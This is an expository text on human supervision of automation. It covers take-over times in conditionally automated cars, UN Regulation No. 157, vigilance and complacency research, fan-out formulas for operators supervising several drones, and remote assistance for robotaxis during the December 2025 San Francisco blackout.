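The median and the spread are invented, and real drivers would depart from the curve in at least two ways. First, people take longer to respond when they have more time. In studies that compared a long budget with a short one, Zhang and colleagues found that the long one added 1.35 seconds to the average, so going from 10 to 15 seconds would probably help less than the table suggests. Second, some participants never react, and researchers leave them out of the average; the curve likewise omits drivers who have fallen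 asleep. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget because accidents may come from extreme cases that averages can't reveal.

### What makes drivers slower or faster

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which is the best evidence in their paper on causes.

| Condition | Compared with | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | No handheld device | +1.33 s |
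| Eyes closed | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 s* |
| Other traffic | Empty road | +0.49 s* |
| Hands-free visual task | No other task | +0.29 s |
| A predictable request | An unpredictable one | −0.54 s* |
| A take-over request | No request | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over | First take-over | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration | Visual warning only | −1.41 s* |

*Five or fewer studies.

A phone slows drivers down mainly because moving their arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the warning. Conversations and mental arithmetic had no clear effect on take-over time, but a conversation could still delay a driver's understanding without delaying his hands. Traffic gives drivers more to check before they act. A study cited by Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*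 found that fog makes no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers take over promptly even when they don't need to.

The averages are also doubtful because of practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded take-overs were not their first. The automated stretches can also be very short. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over. A driver who last had to take over a month ago will probably be slower, though people in a simulator may also see less reason to hurry.

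Staged warnings might recover some of this time. A mild early signal gets the driver to put down his phone and look up, and an urgent one follows if he hasn't taken over. The comparisons above don't test staging itself, but they suggest it would help, because predictable requests and free hands both shorten take-overs. However, drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it.

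The content of the warning seems to matter less for how quickly drivers take over. Zhang and colleagues found that indicating the direction of the hazard did not shorten take-over times, though it might still help a driver choose the right action. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which some drivers got only the message "Please take over" and others also got information about the risk. Zhang and colleagues expect little from new kinds of warning and would rather see trained drivers, longer-range sensors, and a ban on handheld devices wherever a take-over can be urgent.

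### UN Regulation No. 157

Countries that apply *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) use it to approve cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways without the driver's attention. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

The car has to check continuously that the driver could respond, by looking for at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Without them it gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must signal the driver to take over. It also does so if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

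The regulation calls the request a *transition demand*. For a driver who doesn't respond, it goes as follows:

| Time | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Issues the demand, switches off the film on its display and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Escalates the warning |
| From 10 seconds | Starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*: it turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 m/s² |
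| At standstill | Switches the system off and stays put until someone drives it away |

At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in the first 10 seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s², so the sequence needs more than half a kilometre. At 60 km/h it needs about 200 metres. When the point where automation must end is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car has to issue the demand early enough to stop before it. The car can't do this for a load that has just fallen off a lorry, so it issues the demand as soon as it detects the load, and brakes or swerves by itself if a collision is imminent.

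Under these rules, a driver who needs 12 seconds doesn't normally crash, because his car starts to slow down and he can still take over while it does. If the assumed distribution were right, 8.3 per cent of demands would lead the car to at least begin an automatic stop. The protection is weaker after a severe failure of the car or its automation. The car may then start the manoeuvre at once, but the regulation allows for the possibility that the system can no longer meet its requirements.

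A driver can also respond too fast. The car can confirm that he is holding the wheel but not that he has understood the traffic, and once he overrides the system, its manoeuvre no longer protects him.

### Which cars have it

Very few new cars offered conditional automation in late 2026. Mercedes-Benz sold its Drive Pilot system in Germany from May 2022, first for speeds up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the American version worked on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at no more than 40 mph. Mercedes left the system out of its revised S-Class and EQS because of weak demand and high production costs, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The company is developing a version for up to 130 km/h but has given no date.

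BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked at up to 60 km/h and was part of a €6,000 package. DonanımHaber's *Mercedes’in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor* reported that BMW would drop it with the revised 7 Series in April 2026. The article said its replacement would work at up to 130 km/h, require the driver to watch the road and probably cost €1,450. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 system before launch, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

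China is moving the other way, though slowly. In December 2025 it approved two models, which UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* describes as a Changan limited to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing and an Arcfox limited to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) reports that the approvals are conditional and that a second batch is in progress. Volkswagen and BYD have permission only to test. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD's permit covers speeds up to 120 km/h.

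The European withdrawals are poor evidence that drivers took over badly. The carmakers blame cost and weak demand. *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy*, from the trade site Fleetpoint, is the main source that adds the difficulty of handing over control as a reason. But the two explanations overlap. A car that must drive on safely for 10 seconds without help and then stop by itself needs backup systems and a great deal of testing, and the manufacturer bears more of the liability if it fails.

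### Stopping without a person

If a machine can always bring itself to a safe stop, nobody has to take over in time. Level 4 cars work on this principle and need no supervising driver within their set conditions. An automatic stop can begin at once and doesn't depend on anyone being awake. But it ends the journey, when a person could have steered past some traffic cones and carried on. Under Regulation No. 157, the car first signals the driver to take over, then stops itself if the driver doesn't respond.

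An automatic stop doesn't always leave the vehicle safe. The regulation requires the car to choose the stopping place with the least risk, such as a hard shoulder, but a car that can't change lanes by itself stops in its own lane. On a fast motorway, the next driver may be travelling at 36 metres a second. Gentle braking and hazard lights help drivers directly behind more than someone who comes round a bend a minute later. Stopping is also dangerous on a level crossing or in a tunnel filling with smoke, and stalled robotaxis have blocked streets for other road users. The fault that makes a stop necessary can also make it harder, since a car that has lost its side sensors can't check whether the shoulder is free.

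The inspection drone has nowhere safe to stop when it is above a road. Suppose a hazardous fault occurs in 1 flight in 200 and always leaves the operator 10 seconds to take over, and that her take-over times follow the assumed distribution. She would be late about once in 2,400 flights, or roughly once a working year at ten flights a day. If the engineers could keep the damaged drone in the air for 20 seconds, she would be late about once in 30 years, or somewhat more often if she used part of the extra time to think.

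## Watching one machine continuously

In the calculation for a motor failure above a road, the drone signalled the fault. Under supervisory control, the operator also has to find faults that the software misses, such as a motor that slowly loses power while the autopilot compensates for it. To do so, she has to look at the right part of the screen in time and recognise the fault.

### The supervisor's loop

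Thomas Sheridan, the engineer behind the ten levels of automation, divides a supervisor's work into five functions. For one inspection flight, they look like this:

1. **Plan.** She picks towers 40 to 60, reads the forecast, and decides how much wind would end the flight.
2. **Instruct.** She enters the route, the distance from the wires, and the battery level at which the drone turns back. Sheridan calls this teaching.
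3. **Monitor.** The drone flies, and she compares what it does with what she expected.
4. **Intervene.** The drone loses tower 52, so she points the camera at it, steers by hand for a while or calls off the flight.
5. **Learn.** Afterwards she works out that the low sun hid the tower, and moves that stretch to the morning.

She uses what she learns in the next plan, completing the loop. A shorter loop occurs within the flight, because she usually ends an intervention by giving a new instruction and returning to monitoring.

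On a quiet flight she spends nearly all her time monitoring, but how well she does it depends partly on her planning. If she never worked out how much battery the drone should have left at tower 50, she can't tell that 40 per cent is too little.

### Where a supervisor looks

In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist John Senders tried to predict how often people look at each of several instruments. He used a theorem from communications engineering. To reconstruct a fluctuating signal from separate readings, you have to take them at least twice as often as its fastest fluctuation repeats. The number of times that fluctuation repeats per second is the signal's *bandwidth*, W, so an ideal observer has to look 2W times per second. If gusts push the drone towards the wire and back at most once every 10 seconds, W is 0.1 and the operator should check the distance every 5 seconds. The operator rarely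 needs to check a battery that drains steadily.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The number of looks per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44 where the theory predicts 2. In later experiments with six dials, some of them very slow, the relationship was just as linear but the slope was only 0.61. The fastest dial got about half as many looks as the theory requires, and the slowest got more than three times as many. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) attributes the extra looks at slow dials to forgetting, since people grow less sure of a reading as time passes, even if the pointer hasn't moved.

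When Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, their results were close to the originals. They also found that the chance of a look depended on the pointer's angle and speed at that moment, rather than on a fixed schedule. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) examined how participants could tell that a pointer was moving fast before they looked at it. In that study, 33 students did the task while seeing only the area around the point they were looking at. Without peripheral vision, they no longer spread their attention effectively across the dials.

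Senders and colleagues intended their theory for an operator at peak load, and considered the underloaded operator harder to analyse and less important in practice. This is a serious limitation here, because someone watching a single reliable drone is underloaded most of the time.

The SEEV model adds other influences on where people look. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into a NASA program that simulates pilots. Each area of the display gets a score:

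P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The lower-case letters are weights. *Salience* (S) is how much an event stands out, and in the NASA program it runs from 1 for a slight change to 4 for a flashing light. *Effort* (EF) is the angle between the area and the current point of gaze, divided by 90 degrees and capped at 1. *Expectancy* (EX) is how often the person expects something to change there, and the model uses Senders's bandwidth for it. *Value* (V) is how much the information matters to the task.

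Suppose the drone operator is looking at the camera picture and will look next at either the map or the motor display. All weights are 1, and nothing stands out.

| Display | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map, 18 degrees away | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Motor display, 45 degrees away | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

A simple way to turn the scores into chances is to divide each by their sum. The motor display then has a 36 per cent chance of getting the next look, although it matters twice as much as the map. Moving the display to 9 degrees from the camera picture raises that chance to 52 per cent. A flashing warning at the original distance raises it to 85 per cent, but only if the software has detected a problem.

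In a realistic simulation of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions and how pilots distributed their attention. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to laying out a screen. It also suggests why rare faults are a problem. When a motor has run perfectly for months, the operator has little reason to expect a change, so she seldom looks at its display unless she keeps its importance in mind.

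### The chance of looking in time

Suppose a failing motor shows on the display for 30 seconds before the drone becomes uncontrollable, and the operator looks at that display at random moments, once every 20 seconds on average. In any one second, the chance that she doesn't look is about 19 in 20. The chance that she doesn't look for 30 seconds in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.21. With ever finer slices of time, this approaches an exact formula:

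chance of at least one look = 1 − e^(−rw)

Here r is the average number of looks per second and w is the number of seconds available. With one look every 20 seconds on average and 30 seconds available, the chance is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78 per cent. Looking every 5 seconds on average raises it to 99.8 per cent.

All the missed faults in this calculation come from the random timing of the looks, because an operator who looked exactly every 20 seconds would never miss a 30-second window. Real operators' timing is somewhere between random and perfectly regular. They also return sooner to a reading that worried them, which helps them catch faults that develop gradually.

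The formula also counts every look as a success, which is its most serious flaw. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 cockpit-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light on the panel. Pilots missed 48 per cent of the events that came as a complete surprise, and 29 per cent of those that followed an earlier surprise. The pooled data don't show where the pilots were looking, so some may never have looked at the right place.

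A 2018 test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues recorded where drivers looked while they supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour. The car ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had seen the object but hadn't understood that they needed to act.

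How much this matters depends on whether a second look helps. The table compares two assumptions for the 30-second fault. In the first, every look has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the fault, whatever the earlier looks showed. In the second, half of operators recognise the fault at once and the rest never do.

| Average time between looks | Looks in time | Notices in time, if each look has a 50% chance | Notices in time, if half never recognise it |
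|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 78% | 53% | 39% |
| 10 seconds | 95% | 78% | 48% |
| 5 seconds | 99.8% | 95% | 50% |

If operators miss faults through momentary lapses, looking more often solves most of the problem. If they don't know what a weak motor looks like, or trust the autopilot to deal with it, looking more often helps little, and the company should spend its money on training or a clearer display. The test-track crashes look more like a problem of knowledge or trust than of momentary lapses.

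### How detection falls over time

An operator who monitors a machine well at first may miss more as time passes. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second. They were asked to press a key whenever it took a double step, which happened 12 times each half-hour. They caught about 85 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 74 per cent in the second, with only a slight further fall after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection the **vigilance decrement**.

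It can have two causes. The operator may become worse at distinguishing a fault from normal running, or she may demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Researchers separate them by also counting false alarms. They calculate

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the operator catches 85 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of normal readings. An hour later she catches 74 per cent, with false alarms on 2.1 per cent. Her d′ is about 2.7 both times, so she can still tell the two apart equally well and has only become more cautious. Later experiments found both patterns. A true loss of sensitivity was most likely when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

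Growing caution is understandable when faults are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that rarity alone causes misses. In their task, which resembled searching luggage, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. The faults the drone operator watches for are far rarer than that. If she checks the motors every 5 seconds during a 40-minute flight, she makes 480 checks. With a hazardous fault in 1 flight in 200, that is about 96,000 checks per fault.

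Supervising an automated car is much like Mackworth's task. In 2018, Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had people spend 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, watching the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

Psychologists have long disagreed about how well such results apply to real jobs. A control-room operator can stretch, talk to a colleague or read a log, and real faults are often more obvious than a double step. However, laboratory hazards occur far more often than real ones, which should make them easier to catch. The size of the decrement in a working control room is therefore uncertain, but it would be rash to design a job assuming it is zero.

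### Complacency

A machine's record also affects how closely people watch it. **Complacency** means checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment on it in 1993. Their 24 participants, none of them pilots, did simplified cockpit work. They kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the automation missed a malfunction, participants were supposed to notice and correct it.

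Every ten minutes included 16 malfunctions. For some participants, the automation corrected the same number throughout, either 14 or 9. For others, it switched between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82 per cent for those whose automation varied.

The difference probably arose because an unpredictable machine gave people a reason to keep checking it. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures even when the machine's reliability was constant. So people could see the failures, and those in the first experiment missed them because they had moved their attention to their other work.

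Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with three tasks has to leave each one unwatched some of the time, so even the best schedule of checks will miss some faults. To show that a person is complacent, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would check and then show that this person checks less often. By that standard, the 1993 experiment showed that constant reliability lowers detection, but it did not show that participants checked too little. The objection to the term "complacency" is right, but a company still needs its operator to catch the fault.

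The result is also awkward for designers, because steady performance lowered detection, and they would not make a drone less dependable just to keep its operator alert. The automation in the experiment failed at least twice every ten minutes, while the inspection drone may go a month without a hazardous fault. If people relaxed that much with a machine that failed so often, they may well relax more with one that rarely fails.

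### Why watching is tiring

Watching a drone fly normally requires vigilance, and Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in a 2008 review that vigilance is hard mental work. People who do it rate their workload as high on NASA-TLX and report more stress afterwards than before. In some experiments, ultrasound showed blood flowing more slowly through the brain's arteries as people detected fewer signals.

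Monitoring takes effort because the operator has to sustain her attention herself. When she flies by hand, each movement of the drone prompts her next action, but when she only watches, she has to remember what normal flight looks like and keep comparing the screen with it. She also has to keep her mind from wandering to more interesting things, with no cue for when she can safely relax.

Other psychologists think performance declines mainly because the task demands too little, so people get bored and their minds wander. Warm and his colleagues reply that making the signals harder to see raises workload ratings and tends to worsen the decline. This is a good objection, because a harder task should hold people's attention better if boredom were the whole explanation. But high workload ratings don't settle the matter, since people may rate a task as hard because it bores them. The two accounts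 are also compatible, since staying attentive to a dull task can take effort.

### Keeping the supervisor attentive

The oldest remedy is rest. Mackworth found that detection did not decline when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. The inspection company could have two operators swap every half-hour, but it would then pay two people to watch one drone. Some adaptive systems break up the watching more cheaply by giving the operator a task back for a few minutes.

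Another approach is to have operators see faults more often. Software at airport checkpoints inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags, then displays a message that the threat was not real. The company could show simulated motor faults in the same way, as long as the software marked each one as simulated before the operator landed a healthy drone. This would also show which operators can't recognise the fault at all.

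Carmakers have mostly tried to monitor the driver. In a partly automated car, which steers and keeps its distance while the driver supervises, a sensor in the steering wheel can detect a hand on it, and a camera can track where the driver is facing or looking. If the driver looks away for too long, the car gives a warning, then makes the warning stronger, and may then slow down. The steering-wheel sensor is the weaker check because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone.

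In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated driving systems, including how they monitor and warn drivers. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

Filming an operator also does little to prevent accidents if nobody acts on the recordings. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The safety operator had been looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. A camera inside the car was filming the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings.

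In Victor's experiments, reminders were effective at keeping drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 28 per cent of drivers still crashed. A similar system might prompt the drone operator whenever she hadn't checked the motors for 15 seconds. She would then almost always look within the 30 seconds available, but if half of operators never recognise a weak motor, half of these faults would still go unnoticed.

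Information can also reach the operator through another sense. The six conditions in the experiment by Wang and colleagues were screens alone, a vibrating vest alone and both together, each with a simulated car and with a simulated drone. Up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 metres a second, and the vest vibrated at a spot that indicated where each was coming from. Participants then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. Their average scores for awareness (SART) and workload (NASA-TLX) were:

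| Condition | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens alone | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest alone | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Both conditions with the vest raised awareness significantly compared with screens alone, and workload did not differ significantly. However, only screens and vest together significantly raised the understanding component, the part of SART most relevant to awareness. The researchers calculated that their workload test had a power of 0.39, roughly the chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they observed, so with only 18 people it may have missed some workload added by the vest.

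The experiment provides little evidence about long watches. Each trial had about ten seconds of uneventful movement before the hazard, and a sound always announced the hazard, so participants never had to stay alert for something that might not come. The analysis also relies on participants' own judgments of their awareness and doesn't include how accurately they located the vehicles.

Even if the vest works as well as the ratings suggest, it can only signal what the software has detected. It could show the drone operator which side another aircraft is approaching from. But it would stay still if a motor were weakening and the software classified it as normal, and she would have to find the fault on the screen.

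## One supervisor for many machines

If a drone needs its operator's help for one minute in every ten, she is idle most of the time. Giving her more drones lowers the inspection company's wage cost per flight and leaves her fewer idle minutes in which her attention can drift. The company has to work out how many drones she can handle before they spend too long waiting for her.

### The fan-out formula

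Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the *fan-out*. They derive it from two times. **Neglect time** (NT) is how long a machine runs acceptably without attention. It ends when the machine's performance drops below a minimum that the designer has set. **Interaction time** (IT) is how long one intervention takes. The derivation has four steps:

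1. A machine alternates between running alone and getting help, so one full cycle lasts NT + IT.
2. The operator is busy with it for IT out of every cycle, which is a share IT ÷ (NT + IT) of her time. For the drone this is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or a tenth.
3. She can't give away more than all her time, so the largest possible number of machines, N, satisfies N × IT ÷ (NT + IT) = 1.
4. Rearranging gives N = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1.

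For the inspection drones, N = 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. While she helps one drone, the other nine are flying.

With ten drones, the supervisor has no slack. She can keep up only if the drones need her in strict rotation, one each minute, and every intervention takes exactly a minute. If she spends 90 seconds on one drone, the next one waits, and she has no free time later to catch up.

Engineers can raise neglect time without raising fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that works alone for longer but needs such elaborate instructions that the gain disappears. A drone that flew for 18 minutes but took 3 minutes to instruct would have a fan-out of only 7. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, but this doesn't help if the robot needs to arrive quickly.

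Interaction time isn't fixed either. It includes choosing which machine to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. The first two probably take longer as machines are added, because the operator has more to choose from and more to remember. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the main limit on fan-out is recovering the context, however capable the robots are. If the company measured the one-minute interaction time with a single drone, one minute is probably too short for ten drones.

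### Waiting for the operator

In Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, the formula includes the time that a machine spends waiting before the operator attends to it:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time, WT, builds up either because the operator is busy with another machine or because she has not noticed that this one needs attention.

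The wait for a busy operator depends on how many drones she has. Suppose that they need help at random moments and that interventions vary randomly around an average of one minute. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, then gives these averages:

| Drones assigned | Average wait while she is busy | Fan-out with that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 seconds | 6.9 |
| 6 | 43 seconds | 6.2 |
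| 7 | 58 seconds | 5.6 |
| 10 | 2 minutes | 4.0 |

By this measure she can handle six drones but not quite seven. The correction is conservative because the formula counts the minutes she spends helping one drone while another waits twice, once for each drone. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many machines a person will manage.

They tested the idea with 12 people, most with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, using one of four versions of the planning software. The simplest version showed a table of times. The most automated one armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

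Machines waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds when they were in a queue. Including all the waiting lowered the estimated number of machines one operator could supervise by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the software. For the inspection company, an estimate of ten drones per operator would fall to between about three and six.

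One version was meant to help by predicting busy periods and recommending schedule changes, but its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and missed drones that needed immediate attention. Even the most automated version lost 36 per cent.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The researchers also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever it was present and the operator was doing nothing, though she may have been thinking about it. But the gap between 264 and 35 seconds is large and suggests that the company should worry at least as much about drones she has lost track of as about drones in the queue.

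### Seven drones and a gust

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Each inspection drone takes a tenth of the operator's time, so this limit allows seven. The limit is a rule of thumb, since a minute of hard diagnosis and a minute of routine clicking count equally as busy time. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings use the relation between busy time and attention to simulate how workload affects a whole system.

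The supervisor can manage seven drones only if they need help at different times. If a gust comes down the valley and all seven lose their towers at once, she helps the first immediately, the second after a minute, and the last after six minutes. The average wait is three minutes, even though the 70 per cent rule allows her seven drones. A drone that can hover safely only uses some battery while it waits, but one drifting towards a road can't wait that long.

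Experiments haven't produced a universal limit on how many machines one person can supervise. In those that Cummings and Mitchell list, one person controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment in which performance did not decline until operators had more than 16 missiles to redirect, close to the limit of 17 aircraft found for air traffic controllers. Operators generally managed fewer machines when each one needed more manual control.

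### From watching to answering

The fan-out formula accounts for interventions but not for the monitoring between them. An operator who checks the motors of one drone every 5 seconds can check each of seven drones only about every 35 seconds. If she checks at random times, at these average intervals, her chance of looking at a drone's motors during a 30-second fault falls from 99.8 to 58 per cent.

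*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) studied monitoring on its own. Twenty-four people watched between three and nine simulated driverless cars on suburban streets modelled on Coventry in England, and referred any that might need help to a separate remote operator. They monitored best with five to seven cars and coped with brief surges to nine. With three, they tended to micromanage and asked for interventions that the cars didn't need. Giving each person too little to watch can therefore make oversight worse.

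A company with thousands of vehicles can't afford one watcher for every seven. It can instead run something like a call centre, which Chen and colleagues expected armies to need for hundreds of unmanned vehicles. A request goes roughly like this:

1. The machine's software reaches a situation that it can't resolve with enough confidence.
2. It sends a question, with pictures of the scene, to a control room.
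3. The request goes to any agent who is free.
4. The agent studies the scene and answers.
5. The machine acts on the answer or rejects it, and the agent takes the next request.

Drones wait much less for an operator when a group of operators shares them. In the calculation above, a drone waits 58 seconds on average when one operator handles seven. If ten operators share 70 drones, the average wait is about 3 seconds, because somebody is usually free. The operators also no longer have to stay alert for rare events on a quiet screen. However, the operator who answers may never have seen the drone before and has to understand its situation from scratch.

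Sharing doesn't help when every machine needs help at once. With 70 requests and ten operators, the last drone still waits six minutes.

The larger drawback is that the operator no longer looks for errors the software has missed. Suppose motors weaken on 100 flights and the software detects the problem on 90 of them. An operator watching the drones might notice some of the other ten. An operator who only answers requests never sees them, because the software classifies those flights as normal and sends no request.

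Engineers can make the software ask for help sooner, but it will then make more unnecessary requests. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a security system that shows the guard whichever camera picture has the most movement. In a wind storm, the guard sees mainly waving trees and would do better to check each camera in turn. The design therefore depends on how well a machine can judge its own competence. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) propose a set of measures for this ability.

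### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Driverless taxis are the largest public test of this arrangement. In **remote assistance**, a person at a distance answers queries from a vehicle that keeps control of its own driving. This differs from *remote driving*, in which the person steers and brakes.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the American robotaxi company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. This total includes a team based in the United States that handles harder cases, such as collisions and coordination with emergency services. The agents respond to requests rather than monitoring the vehicles continuously, and the car's software can use or reject their advice. The median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

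These delays are short compared with the time an agent needs to understand a scene. A quarter of a second would matter a lot if the agent were steering the car, but it would hardly affect a decision about whether a road is closed.

Dividing the fleet by the staff gives 43 vehicles per agent. Elektroniktidningen (2026) reports 40 vehicles per operator for the Chinese company WeRide in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and 20 for its competitor Pony AI. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide has three cars per operator. The magazine treats the ratio as a measure of how mature the technology is, but notes that the companies drive in different places.

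The ratio is a better guide to labour costs than to workload. An agent's workload depends on two more numbers:

busy share = vehicles per agent × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

Suppose one agent serves 40 cars that each send a request every four hours, and each request takes her 30 seconds. She is busy for 5 minutes an hour, or 8 per cent of the time. A colleague serves three cars in a new city. Each car sends ten requests an hour, and each request takes him 90 seconds. He is busy for 45 minutes an hour, or 75 per cent of the time, with less than a tenth as many cars.

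Staff may also have other work. Duke University (2021) listed communicating with passengers among the possible new duties of dispatchers for automated vehicles, besides allocating vehicles, planning for contingencies and logging events. A fleet count also includes cars that are parked or charging.

Waymo's figures allow a rough upper bound on how much help its cars get. The cars drive just over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty. If the agents were busy 70 per cent of the time, the cars would be getting a minute of help every 8 miles. They could be getting far less, but outsiders can't calculate the true figure. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven American companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it.

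Even a known average would reveal little about the worst hour.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Traffic lights went dark on major roads, congestion spread, and police officers had to direct traffic at some intersections. Waymo's cars began to stop in intersections and traffic lanes.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explained what had happened. The company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that its choice is the safest. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

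That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests for confirmation spiked. A backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over, and returned them to its depots in waves.

The total work could have been small. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a half-minute request, 70 agents, the staffing level Waymo reported two months later, could have answered them all in 50 minutes, provided the requests arrived evenly and the agents had nothing else to do. Compared with the day's average workload, that staffing would have looked generous. But the outage made many cars send requests at once, as the gust did with the seven drones.

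Delays can also cause more delays, because a car waiting in a traffic lane for an answer blocks the cars behind it, some of which may be robotaxis that then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures of the blackout showed robotaxis blocking one another. Before Waymo published its account, he suggested several explanations, including failed wireless networks and cars that rejected everything the agents recommended. He also suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle. Waymo later confirmed the backlog but didn't explain how it sorted the requests.

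Hiring more agents would reduce a backlog, but most of them would be idle on an ordinary day. The backlog would do less harm if cars could always wait somewhere safe. Smith says a car is arguably not Level 4 if it simply pauses in moving traffic where a human driver would not.

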